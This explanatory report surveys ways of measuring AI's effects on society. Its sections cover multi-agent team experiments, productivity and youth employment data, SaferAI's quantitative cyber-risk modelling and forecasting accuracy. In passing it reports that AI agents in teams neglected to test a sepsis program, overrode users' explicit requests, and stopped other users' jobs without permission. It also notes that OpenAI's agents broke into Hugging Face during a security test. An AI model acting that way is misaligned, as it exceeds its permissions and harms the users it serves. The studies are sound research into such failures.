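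With a single user, the harm to each of the other patients is 12 seconds, which nobody would notice. The harm grows as more people use assistants, and it also depends on what the clinic does. If the clinic started charging for missed appointments, people might tell their assistants to stop holding spare ones, and the harm would disappear without any change to the model. A test of one model with one user would not show how adoption or the clinic's policies affect the harm.

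### Teams of AI agents

Researchers can repeat an experiment on a group of AI agents many times, though they cannot rerun a society without AI. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model that behaves safely alone also does so in a team. In one task, agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

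No program can meet both the safety goal and the cost goal, so the agents had to choose between them. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of them means treating at least 27 patients at $4,000 each. Discharging the other 73 costs $500 each, which brings the average to at least $1,445 per patient, above the cost goal.

The researchers compared one agent with a team of nine that ran on the same model: a project manager that divided up the work and eight programmers that each wrote one part. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's programs caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than the single agent's. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the difference was about one point. But in a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap (3 points), while the other models' teams scored 12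 to 17 points lower than their single agents. A developer could not have predicted a team's behaviour from the model's capability or from its results in the other task.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, the tendency psychologists have observed in emergencies for each bystander to leave helping to the others. Agents in teams ran the finished program on real data less often, so they noticed less often that it missed patients. When they did notice, they were less likely to fix it. Across all five models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more of the cases than teams did. The gap shrank to 4 points after the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it.

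This analysis relies on correlations. Another model identified these behaviours in the transcripts, and it had access to each run's outcome. It had to support its verdicts with quotations, but it may still have been biased towards finding negligence in the bad runs. In the news task, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the models.

Peer review did not reliably help, even when reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. A group chat helped somewhat with two of the models in the sepsis task. In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote a safety specification for the whole system and one programmer became the safety lead, with authority to change any part of the code. In the sepsis task, this raised the share of cases caught by 32 percentage points over the ordinary team, compared with 26 for the lead alone and 15 for the specification alone.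 The specification did not make agents test more, so it probably worked by making each of them more cautious. Srinivasan and colleagues studied only Anthropic's Claude models, and other companies' models may respond differently.

### Agents that work for different people

The agents in those teams shared a goal. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents that each served a different user and had to share something scarce. They compared teams whose agents could message one another with a single agent, the coordinator, that served everybody. The results for two models in three of their four settings were:

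| Shared resource | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for merging code before a deadline | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

The first two rows show the value of the completed work as a share of the highest achievable value. The last row shows how often an urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient also got a new one.

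The causes differed between settings. In the computing task, many agents never acted. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. In the clinic, Opus 5's agents often had the facts they needed but booked the patient for a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. On comparable runs, Opus 5's clinic teams succeeded less often with direct messages (69.5%) than without them (81.0%), so more communication did not always help.

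A group of agents can also score well despite conflict among them. In the computing task, agents from OpenAI and Alibaba's Qwen family stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission about four to seven times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario.

Some of the gaps were easy to close. When every clinic agent was told to insist on a same-day appointment, act on information from relatives and book before ending the call, Opus 5's teams succeeded 95.3% of the time, more often than the coordinator. The poor results are therefore evidence about particular ways of organising agents, and are not inevitable whenever everyone has their own. The comparison also favours the coordinator because it sees every user's request, and competitors or strangers may not want to share that much. Every group in the study used AI, so the results cannot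 show whether people would be worse off with agents than if they arranged things themselves.

### From simulated groups to real ones

An accurate average of individual agents' behavior may not be enough to predict the group's result. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents had to divide their requests between two resources, A and B. A group could finish all eight of its jobs only if at least six requests went to A and at least two to B. The researchers showed each agent a number, which in one condition was different for every agent in a group. With one model, 158 of 216 requests went to A in this condition, compared with 160 when the numbers did not vary within groups. The total hardly changed, but the requests were split differently within the groups, and nine of the 24 groups finished every job.

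These experiments are strong evidence that tests of single agents do not predict how groups behave, but weak evidence about how often groups will fail in practice. This is because Srinivasan and colleagues designed their tasks so that safety and savings had to conflict, and Paliskara and colleagues made the resources too scarce for everyone. In real use, a programmer might notice that nobody has tested the program, or a patient might ring the clinic again. But real groups may also be larger, run for longer and include agents from several companies, with nobody able to appoint a safety lead.

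Failures also occur outside simulations. Paliskara and colleagues cite the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while working on a security test.

### Rising scores and modest productivity growth

Economic data cover real people and whole countries, but researchers don't control the conditions. If benchmark scores translated directly into economic value, the effect should be large by now. Scores on software-engineering benchmarks rose from 4.4% to 71.7% between 2023 and 2024 (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, 2026). By 2025, models matched or beat professionals in nearly half of the comparisons on GDPval, and they have improved a great deal since.

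Labour productivity is the value of what people produce per hour of work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* first estimated that it grew by 2.1% in American businesses outside farming over the year to the third quarter of 2026. In December, the bureau's *Productivity and Costs* (2026) revised this to 2.4%. Growth has averaged 2.2% a year since 1947 and 2.3% since the end of 2019, three years before ChatGPT appeared, so the latest year was good but not unusual.

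*The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) estimates AI's effect on spending separately. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former chair of the US president's Council of Economic Advisers, ran the Federal Reserve's model of the economy with and without the surge in data-centre construction. Spending on data centres and their equipment had reached 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, but about 1 percentage point of that went on imports, which do not add to American output. In the model, the surge raised GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% when combined with the accompanying stock market boom.

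These estimates measure the effect of building AI, not its usefulness. A data centre adds to GDP while it is being built, even if nobody ever uses it. Furman left productivity gains out of the simulation and describes the signs of them as "debatable and not large". The boom also affects people who never use a chatbot. Liberty Street Economics (2026), published by the New York Fed, reports that demand from AI companies has pushed up prices over the past two years and that the costs are reaching consumer electronics.

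Some observers think the economy is starting to see productivity gains from AI. *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reported this view in February, and the economics blog aleximas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, saw signs of the gains in data revised sharply upwards in March. But Federal Reserve economists conclude that the recent rise in productivity growth is mostly due to causes that predate generative AI. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, still expect large effects eventually.

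### Why the gains may be hard to see

Many firms hardly use AI. About 18% of US firms had adopted it by the end of 2025, according to Census Bureau data in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy* (Allen, 2026). *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed executives and found adoption "widespread but shallow".

Benchmark tasks are also only part of a job. If AI halves the time an accountant needs for tasks that fill 30% of the week, it saves 15% of the accountant's hours. If one worker in ten saves that much, the country saves 1.5% of its working hours. If the savings arrive over three years, they add about half a percentage point a year to productivity growth, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations. The bureau's two estimates differed by 0.3 points.

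Faster work at one stage can lengthen the queue at the next. Suppose programmers write three patches a day and maintainers can review four. If AI enables the programmers to write eight, the maintainers can still approve at most four, so output rises by only a third. To gain more, the project would have to change how it reviews code. Rinehart (2026), in testimony to the US Senate's banking committee, describes a similar delay with electricity. Factory owners had arranged their machines around one large central engine, and they got the full benefit of electric motors only if they redesigned the building.

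Such redesign can make productivity look worse than it is. If a firm with 100 employees assigns five of them to work out how to use AI, its sales may fall by 5% while its hours stay the same. Statisticians then record a fall in productivity, because they mostly don't count the new procedures as output. When the procedures start to increase output, recorded productivity rises again, a pattern economists call the J-curve. In an interview reported in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* ("Has AI really raised productivity?") (冯, 2026), Furman estimated that perhaps 10% of firms already see large gains, while most barely use the technology and some are losing productivity as they learn. Furman put AI's total contribution since 2019 at about half a percentage point, less than a tenth of a point a year.

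People can also overestimate the gains from AI. Baslandze and colleagues found that executives perceived larger gains than their firms' figures showed. The figures may omit some gains, but the executives could also be mistaken, like the developers in METR's study who believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

It is plausible that the benefits are still to come, but today's weak growth cannot refute that. A better test is whether productivity is growing faster in the industries that use AI most. In *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, Cakir Melek and Miller (2026) found that it is, but that AI adoption explains little of the national increase. Slow adoption is the explanation that best fits these findings and the one that surveys measure most directly. Estimates of how much the bottlenecks and the missing output matter are still mostly guesswork.

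### Young workers in exposed occupations

An occupation is *exposed* to AI if a language model could do or speed up many of its tasks. Exposure is therefore closer to a measure of AI capability than to a record of what employers do. Brynjolfsson and colleagues combined exposure scores with payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million American employees each month. They followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, so firms that opened or closed could not affect the result.

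They found no sign of widespread job losses, but a large difference among workers aged 22 to 25. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment in this age group fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest:

employment relative to the less exposed group = 0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81

Young people's employment in exposed occupations was 19% below the level it would have reached had it kept pace. Employers mainly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. Older workers in the same occupations showed no comparable gap, so a general slump in those occupations is unlikely to be the cause.

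Brynjolfsson and colleagues present this as a description, not as proof that AI is responsible. Some of the trends began before ChatGPT, and the gap shrinks when they account for education and is smaller in national surveys than in their payroll sample.

In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used a national survey and found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026. They compared the change in recent graduates' unemployment with the changes among older graduates and young people without a degree. This method, *difference-in-differences*, removes the effect of anything that affects all the groups equally, such as a recession. Counting people who want a job but have stopped looking did not change the result.

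The two studies need not contradict each other. A graduate who cannot find a programming job may work in a shop instead. That reduces young people's employment in an exposed occupation but does not raise unemployment.

Other studies disagree more directly. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), from a group directed by Brynjolfsson, summarises several of them. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that junior employment fell sharply at American firms that adopted AI, compared with firms that did not. Humlum and Vestergaard found the same decline among young people in Denmark, but it was unrelated to whether firms encouraged staff to use AI. Lambert and Schindler attribute the fall in junior hiring to remote work, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues say the gap they found persists after accounting for remote work. The Banque de France's *Generative AI* reports that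 permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI, but that total employment at firms using AI intensively does not differ significantly from that at other firms.

The evidence against large overall job losses is fairly consistent up to mid-2026. There is also good evidence, at least in the payroll data, that fewer young people are entering occupations exposed to AI, but the cause of this decline is still unsettled.

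### What would have happened without AI

To attribute a social change to AI, researchers have to estimate what would have happened without AI. Nobody can observe this, so every estimate relies on a substitute. Furman uses a model of the economy, which gives a precise answer that depends on its assumptions, such as that 75% of the additional data-centre investment was imported. Employment researchers mostly compare exposed occupations with less exposed ones, which is reliable only if both groups would have followed the same trend without AI. Researchers can check whether the two groups followed the same trend before ChatGPT, and in the payroll data they did not always do so.

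As in the clinic, one group's use of AI can also affect the group that researchers compare it with. Suppose exposed and unexposed occupations each employ 100 young people, and AI leads five to move from the exposed group to the unexposed one. The exposed group now employs 95 and the unexposed group 105, a gap of 9.5%, even though the exposed group lost only 5% of its jobs and total employment did not change.

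Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that do not gives evidence closer to actual use, but firms choose whether to adopt. A growing company may buy AI and hire more people for the same reason, while one in trouble may buy AI to justify cuts it had already planned. Brynjolfsson and colleagues add that firms may stop hiring because they expect better AI soon, in which case the effect comes before adoption.

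The most convincing evidence would come from introducing AI to offices, schools or towns in random order. Researchers could then measure the effects on everyone in each place, including people who do not use the system. This would still miss effects that spread between places, such as falling wages across a profession. Where randomisation is impossible, a finding deserves more confidence if several imperfect comparisons agree, but comparisons of AI's effects on young workers do not yet agree.

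### An early measure of human autonomy

Productivity and employment are weak measures of whether people still control their own affairs. Researchers can measure part of this control by counting how often AI agents follow a person's explicit request when they make a decision together. Paliskara and colleagues did so in their fourth setting, in which personal assistants arranged a shared meal or trip for 4, 8 or 16 simulated users. In each scenario, one user had a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish or eating early because of medication.

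The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the teams did. In 65% to 77% of team runs, depending on the model, at least one agent overrode the request, for example by removing an item the user had asked for. Often the agent that placed the order had not yet read the message. When the researchers reran failed Opus 5 runs and blocked the order until the agent had read all its messages, the agents honoured the request in 73.1% of reruns, compared with 45.5% of reruns without the block. The measure can therefore help a developer find and fix a fault.

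This is still an immature measure of autonomy in society. No real people took part, and having a request followed is only a small part of controlling one's life. There is also no figure for how often friends ignore such requests when they order without AI, so it is unclear whether this failure rate would be a change for the worse. Economists can compare today's unemployment with decades of surveys that asked the same questions. To track autonomy in the same way, researchers would have to ask real users repeatedly, over many years, whether they got what they requested and whether they could have objected.

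## Turning test results into estimates of harm

A developer deciding whether to release an AI model that might help criminals break into computers has to estimate the harm beforehand. Economic data cover only what has already happened, and a benchmark score alone does not provide an estimate. A *risk model* describes the steps from a hazard to a harm and gives a probability or quantity for each. Some of these numbers come from tests of the AI model, while others are facts about people and targets, such as how many criminals attempt a certain kind of attack and how much it costs the victims.

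Comparing an AI model with a limit on harm requires a risk model. US aviation rules, for example, set a limit of less than one failure that would prevent safe flight and landing per billion flight hours. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) of SaferAI, a non-profit organisation, cite this rule in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* and point out that AI developers set thresholds for capabilities instead of harm. The European Union's code of practice asks developers of the most advanced models to use "state of the art" risk modelling. But experts have not agreed on what counts as state of the art, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* by Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 specialists.

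### The risk formula

For attacks by criminals or states, SaferAI multiplies four factors:

expected damage per year = actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of success × damage per success

Suppose 20 criminal groups each attempt a certain attack five times a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $3 million. An AI model then raises the success rate to 3%. It also speeds up the work, so each group makes eight attempts:

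without AI: 20 × 5 × 2% × $3 million = $6 million

with a higher success rate: 20 × 5 × 3% × $3 million = $9 million

with more attempts as well: 20 × 8 × 3% × $3 million = $14.4 million

Neither change is dramatic, but together they more than double the damage.

An attacker has to complete several steps, so the probability of success is the product of the probabilities for each step. If three steps succeed 50%, 20% and 20% of the time, the whole attack succeeds 2% of the time. An AI model that raises one of the 20% steps to 30% raises the total to 3%. Help with a step that already works 95% of the time could add only a little. A risk model can therefore show which abilities matter most and where a safeguard would prevent the most damage.

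A programming benchmark provides fairly direct evidence about one or two of the steps, and may also indicate how much faster attackers could work. It doesn't measure how many people want to commit the crime, how the police respond or whether victims have backups. Two AI models with the same score could cause very different amounts of damage if the public can download one of them and the other has effective safeguards.

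### SaferAI's six steps

Murray and colleagues divide the work into six steps:

1. Choose the scenarios to model, each with a type of attacker, target and attack.
2. Divide each scenario into parameters, such as the number of attackers and the chance of completing each step.
3. Estimate the baseline, which is the value of every parameter without AI.
4. Choose indicators of what an AI model can do, such as benchmark scores.
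5. Estimate the uplift, here the change in each parameter when attackers use an AI model with a given score.
6. Combine the estimates into a figure for the whole scenario.

One group of researchers sorted cyberattacks into categories that allow 560 combinations of attacker, target and attack. They kept the combinations that are plausible, have been common or are likely to change with AI. Dividing a scenario into smaller steps makes each step easier to estimate, but adds work and can introduce errors. For example, two experts may imagine different routes to the same goal, and their combined answers may describe an attack that nobody would carry out.

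The baseline comes from crime statistics and past cases, and an outside specialist reviews it. To test this review, the team secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent to one reviewer, who objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but it shows only that one specialist noticed planted errors. Specialists may still share mistaken beliefs about the true probabilities.

Murray and colleagues consider uplift studies more comprehensive indicators than benchmarks, but these studies are expensive and each applies only to particular AI models. They also found too few incident reports to use. They therefore rely on benchmarks that are relevant, respected by researchers and not yet saturated.

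### Monte Carlo simulation

A single figure such as $14.4 million hides how uncertain the inputs are. Suppose the experts are sure about the 20 groups and the $3 million, but consider 4, 8 and 12 attempts equally likely, and also success rates of 1%, 3% and 5%. The expected damage in millions of dollars is then:

| Attempts per group | 1% succeed | 3% succeed | 5% succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.4 | 7.2 | 12.0 |
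| 8 | 4.8 | 14.4 | 24.0 |
| 12 | 7.2 | 21.6 | 36.0 |

If the two factors vary independently, all nine results are equally likely. The average is still $14.4 million, but the figure has a one in three chance of being above $20 million.

A real risk model has many uncertain factors, each with a continuous range of values, so nobody can list every combination. In a *Monte Carlo simulation*, a computer picks a random value for each factor, weighted by how likely the experts consider each value. It multiplies the values, records the result and repeats this thousands of times. If a third of the results are above $20 million, the estimated probability of exceeding that amount is one in three. SaferAI takes all the values in each round from the same expert, so that one person's high estimates are multiplied together.

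The simulation gives a range for the average damage per year, but damage in a particular year can fall far outside it. With 160 attempts and a 3% success rate, about five attacks succeed each year. If 99 out of 100 successful attacks cost $1 million each and the other costs $201 million, the average is still $3 million. Damage would be around $5 million in most years, but more than $200 million in about one year in 20. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably underestimates the total risk when rare disasters cause much of the damage, and they recommend modelling these disasters separately.

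### The IDEA procedure

No data directly link benchmark scores to criminals' success rates. SaferAI therefore asks specialists to suppose that a certain benchmark task is the hardest one an AI model can reliably solve. The specialists then estimate how likely a criminal group with full access to the model is to complete a step of the attack.

It collects the answers with a form of *expert elicitation*, a structured way to obtain numerical estimates from specialists. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues describe the procedure, called IDEA for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*. Each expert studies the question and gives a private estimate. The experts then see one another's answers and discuss them with a facilitator. Each then gives a second private estimate, and the organisers combine these mathematically,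 for example by averaging them. The experts do not have to agree, because the discussion is meant to share evidence and clear up misunderstandings.

For most quantities, experts give four numbers: the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and how confident they are that the truth lies between the two extremes. An expert might answer 1%, 6%, 3% and 80%. If the expert judges their own uncertainty well, about eight in ten of the ranges they give with 80% confidence will contain the truth. Experts give the extremes first because people who start with a best guess tend to set the extremes too close to it.

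The procedure has been useful where researchers could check the answers. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) asked 76 people to estimate 14 future events on the Great Barrier Reef and compared their answers with what happened. Their paper, *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, reports that the procedure improved the estimates. *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process*, written by some of the procedure's developers, reports that it has also helped people predict which research findings other scientists could replicate. These results give weaker support for using it on AI, because estimating what criminals could do with a hypothetical AI model is a less familiar task.

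### From a benchmark score to a probability

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) tested this approach on the creation and use of malicious software, one step of an attack on a large company. Their study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, used Cybench, a benchmark of 40 security puzzles from competitions. They selected five that had taken the fastest human teams between seven minutes and five and a half hours.

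The team invited 20 experts and 11 accepted, but only seven answered every question. The team excluded two for misunderstanding the question, which left five. It told participants to assume a 25% chance of success without AI. On average, they estimated that the best AI models of the time would raise this to 30–35%, and that an AI model able to solve the hardest puzzles would raise it to 40–65%.

The experts had worked in two groups. One thought an AI model that could solve difficult puzzles would greatly help criminals with limited technical skills. The other thought isolated puzzles reveal little about real attacks, in which many problems are connected. For the second-hardest puzzle, the three remaining experts in the first group gave final estimates of 55% to 60%, while both experts in the second group gave 33%.

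The published answers also suggest that discussion strongly influenced the experts' estimates. The groups' averages for this puzzle were 18 percentage points apart before discussion and 25 points apart afterwards. Five people are too few to establish a pattern, but the same result in a larger study would be worrying, because it would suggest that an expert's estimate depends on who else takes part in the discussion.

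The study lists its small sample and short time, about 15 minutes per puzzle, as limitations. Some participants felt pressure to raise their estimate each time because the puzzles became harder. Others were unsure how well the company defended itself, or whether the AI model could solve the puzzle every time or only once. The study concludes that more puzzles of this kind would not settle the disagreement and recommends tests that resemble the real steps more closely, such as uplift studies.

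### Nine models of cyber risk

SaferAI's *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applied the full method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from fraud by amateurs to espionage by states. Its indicators were Cybench and BountyBench, a benchmark based on real software flaws. It considered the best AI available in October 2025 and a hypothetical model that could solve even the hardest tasks selected from the two benchmarks.

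The team approached 43 specialists, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to make about 50 sets of estimates for a single scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. For the other eight scenarios, the team replaced the specialists with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which answered as five invented experts with different backgrounds.

With the AI of October 2025, expected damage rose in seven of the nine scenarios and fell in two. It rose the most for fraud by amateurs. The main cause of the increase varied by scenario, but it was never more frequent attempts by each attacker. In most scenarios, the estimates of damage also became more uncertain as the AI became more capable.

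The two decreases may partly reflect the way the method handles uncertainty. It calculates the average of a quantity such as the damage per attack as:

average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

Suppose the baseline estimates of damage are $1 million (lowest), $2 million (most likely) and $21 million (highest), which gives a weighted average of $5 million. If the simulated expert answers $1 million, $3 million and $5 million for attacks with AI, the average falls to $3 million, even though the most likely damage has risen. Claude often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline. The study lists this as one cause of the decreases, along with Claude's reasoning that AI tools might hinder skilled attackers.

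The simulated experts were also more cautious than the human ones. In the ransomware scenario, where the team could compare the two groups, the simulated experts' probabilities differed from the human estimates by only 6% on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Because these factors multiply, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. The results for the other eight scenarios may therefore be too low.

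The study describes its results as illustrative and advises against using the numbers directly for decisions without further validation. It describes them as useful for comparing risks and setting priorities. Even these uses require caution, because the problem with narrow ranges affects some scenarios more than others and could change how they rank.

### Invented precision and shared errors

Multiplying guesses can produce a number that looks more scientific than it is. If each of the four factors in the formula is 50% too high, the result is about five times too high. Adding detail does not necessarily help. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop warned that a detailed risk model based on poor data can give a false sense of accuracy.

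A probability can also mislead if it is unclear what it refers to. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that a harm can be very unlikely in one conversation and very likely over a year. A cautious regulator might use the upper end of the range of estimates, while one worried about unnecessary rules might use the lower end. Publishing the whole range makes this choice visible, but regulators still have to make it.

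Monte Carlo simulation represents the uncertainty that experts report, but it cannot correct mistakes they share. If nine experts all overestimate how closely a benchmark resembles real crime, averaging their answers preserves the error. Simulated experts may share more mistakes than human ones, because SaferAI's five all ran on the same AI model. Jackson and colleagues also consider it circular to ask AI systems to estimate the danger of AI systems. Evaluation awareness might bias the answers of more capable AI models.

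The factors may also be correlated. An AI model that helps attackers succeed more often probably helps them work faster too. If low values in the earlier table always occur with low values, middle with middle and high with high, only $2.4 million, $14.4 million and $36 million remain possible. The average rises to $17.6 million, and the chance of more than $30 million rises from one in nine to one in three. SaferAI accounts for part of this by linking the factors to benchmark scores, but ignores some connections, such as new criminals joining in when attacks succeed more often. Modelling every connection would be a lot of work, since 5 factors form 10 pairs and 10 factors form 45.

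### Missing scenarios and missing outcomes

A risk model covers only the attacks its makers thought of. SaferAI's choice of attacks favours familiar kinds, and SaferAI acknowledges that AI may make new ones possible. The method works especially poorly for attacks that nobody attempts today. Their baseline is zero, so an estimate that AI will double the number of attempts still gives zero.

Workshop participants concluded that many current estimates may be lower bounds on the total risk. A lower bound can show that a risk is too high but cannot show that it is acceptable. If the limit is $10 million a year and the modelled attacks cause $14.4 million in losses, the total is over the limit regardless of how much the omitted attacks add. If the modelled attacks cause $6 million, the total could still be over the limit. However, SaferAI's estimates are not strictly lower bounds, because some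 of its assumptions raise them. It assumes that attackers have full access to the AI model's abilities and that defenders do not improve their protection in response.

The hardest problem is checking the estimates, because researchers have few outcomes to compare them with. Insurers can compare a model of flood damage with records of floods, but the catastrophes that AI risk models describe have not happened. The lack of biological attacks in recent years at least limits how high the baseline can be. Cyberattacks are common, but victims often keep them secret, and published estimates of the damage vary widely. As more criminals use AI, researchers will also find it harder to observe what criminals can achieve without it.

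SaferAI replies that explicit numbers can be found wrong and then corrected. If a risk model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and consistent yearly figures show no change, its makers have to review their assumptions. A forecast of a "significant" increase is much harder to refute.

This argument is good when the effect is large. In the example, two attacks succeed in an average year without AI, and a tenfold increase to 20 would be unmistakable. If the success rate rose only from 2% to 3%, there would be three successful attacks in an average year. Even without AI, chance alone would produce three or more in about one year out of three. Detecting such a change could take many years of data, and the AI models would change during that time.

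Researchers can check parts of a risk model sooner. SaferAI hopes to publish predictions for uplift studies before their results are known, and *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a relevant kind of study run at RAND. Records of misuse can also help. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), from Anthropic, sorts a year of observed attacks using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics. SaferAI uses the same catalogue to divide attacks into steps, so researchers could compare its estimates with the steps for which attackers use AI, although such records include only detected misuse.

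Jackson and colleagues recommend listing the evidence for every assumption and reviewing it when circumstances change, such as when a much more capable AI model appears. They also suggest building several risk models with different assumptions. If their estimates of total damage differ but the same safeguard would prevent the most damage in all of them, a developer can still decide what to do first.

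SaferAI's estimates already need updating, because they use Claude Sonnet 4.5's Cybench result to represent the best AI of October 2025, and much more capable models have appeared since. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tracks this progress in cyber tasks with time horizons like METR's. SaferAI's mapping also can't be used to measure further progress once AI models saturate the two benchmarks.

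### Harms without an attacker

The formula fits an attack because someone attempts it, and the attempt either succeeds or fails. It is a poor fit for the decline in hiring of young workers, because many employers may each hire slightly fewer people, no single decision causes the harm, and the workers may find other jobs. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this limit and do not claim that their method works for labour disruption or bias.

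For such harms, researchers can ask experts about the outcome directly. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts how likely each of a range of risks was to cause different levels of harm over the next five years, and 214 of them completed all three rounds. The severity levels cover physical and financial damage as well as harm to rights, democracy and wellbeing. In one of the two scenarios, governments and organisations take practical, cost-effective measures against the risks. Experts can answer such questions without describing every step that leads to the harm, but this makes it harder to find the mistaken assumption if an estimate turns out to be wrong.

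## Forecasts and scenarios of AI's effects

The 272 experts who rated the risks of AI were forecasting the next five years, and nobody can check most of their answers yet. Older forecasts about AI, whose outcomes are known, give some idea of how far to trust the experts' answers, but nearly all of those forecasts concern what AI models can do. Forecasts of AI's effects on people are more recent, and very few have known outcomes.

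### Scores, abilities and social effects

Forecasters who predict "AI progress" may mean different things by it. For the medicine chatbot, one might predict its score on next year's pharmacy exam, another whether it will be able to get the relevant facts from a worried parent, and a third whether fewer children will be poisoned. Poisonings depend on parents and pharmacies as well as the model, so a forecast of them can go wrong in more ways than a forecast of the exam score.

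*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviews forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most valuable work as well as people. RAND published the review, which was drafted mainly by AI models under the researchers' direction. It makes a similar distinction between when an ability first appears, when it is widely used and when it measurably changes society, so a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 can both be right.

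In a 2023 survey, AI researchers' forecasts varied widely with the outcome they were asked to predict. The median estimate for when machines would outperform people at every task was 2047, but for the full automation of labour it was 2116. Part of that 69-year difference probably comes from the wording of the questions. The automation estimate was also less stable. In a survey one year earlier, the two estimates were 2060 and 2164, so the automation estimate moved by 48 years and the other by 13.

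### Brier scores and calibration

A forecast of 70% is not wrong just because the event fails to happen. Researchers therefore judge forecasters on many questions, usually with the *Brier score*:

Brier score = (forecast probability − outcome)²

The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Suppose a forecaster gives the medicine chatbot an 80% chance of passing the exam and gives a 30% chance that poisonings will rise. The chatbot passes, and poisonings do not rise:

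exam: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04

poisonings: (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09

average: (0.04 + 0.09) ÷ 2 = 0.065

Lower scores are better. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25, and someone who gives 95% to an event that does not happen scores 0.90.

Forecasters are *calibrated* if the events to which they give a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. Suppose regulators withdraw 30 of 100 chatbots. A forecaster who gave every chatbot a 30% chance of withdrawal was perfectly calibrated but did not identify which chatbots were more likely to be withdrawn, and scores 0.21. Another forecaster gave a 60% chance to 40 chatbots, of which regulators withdrew 24, and a 10% chance to the other 60, of which they withdrew six. That forecaster was also perfectly calibrated but gets a better score of 0.15.

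EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) summarises an analysis of about one million questions from four forecasting platforms. The collective forecasts were generally well calibrated, meaning that events happened about as often as predicted, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. A platform's good average record is therefore not enough reason to trust its forecasts about AI.

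### A record of underestimating AI

In 2021, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt organised a contest in which forecasters predicted the best score a year later on MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics problems. They expected 12.7%, and the result was 50.3%.

A larger test began in 2022, when 169 specialists and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in forecasting competitions) took part in a tournament on threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their answers with the outcomes of the 38 questions settled so far. On AI, the average probabilities they had given to what actually happened were:

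| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The specialists did better on these four questions, but across all 38 the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were much more accurate than educated members of the public.

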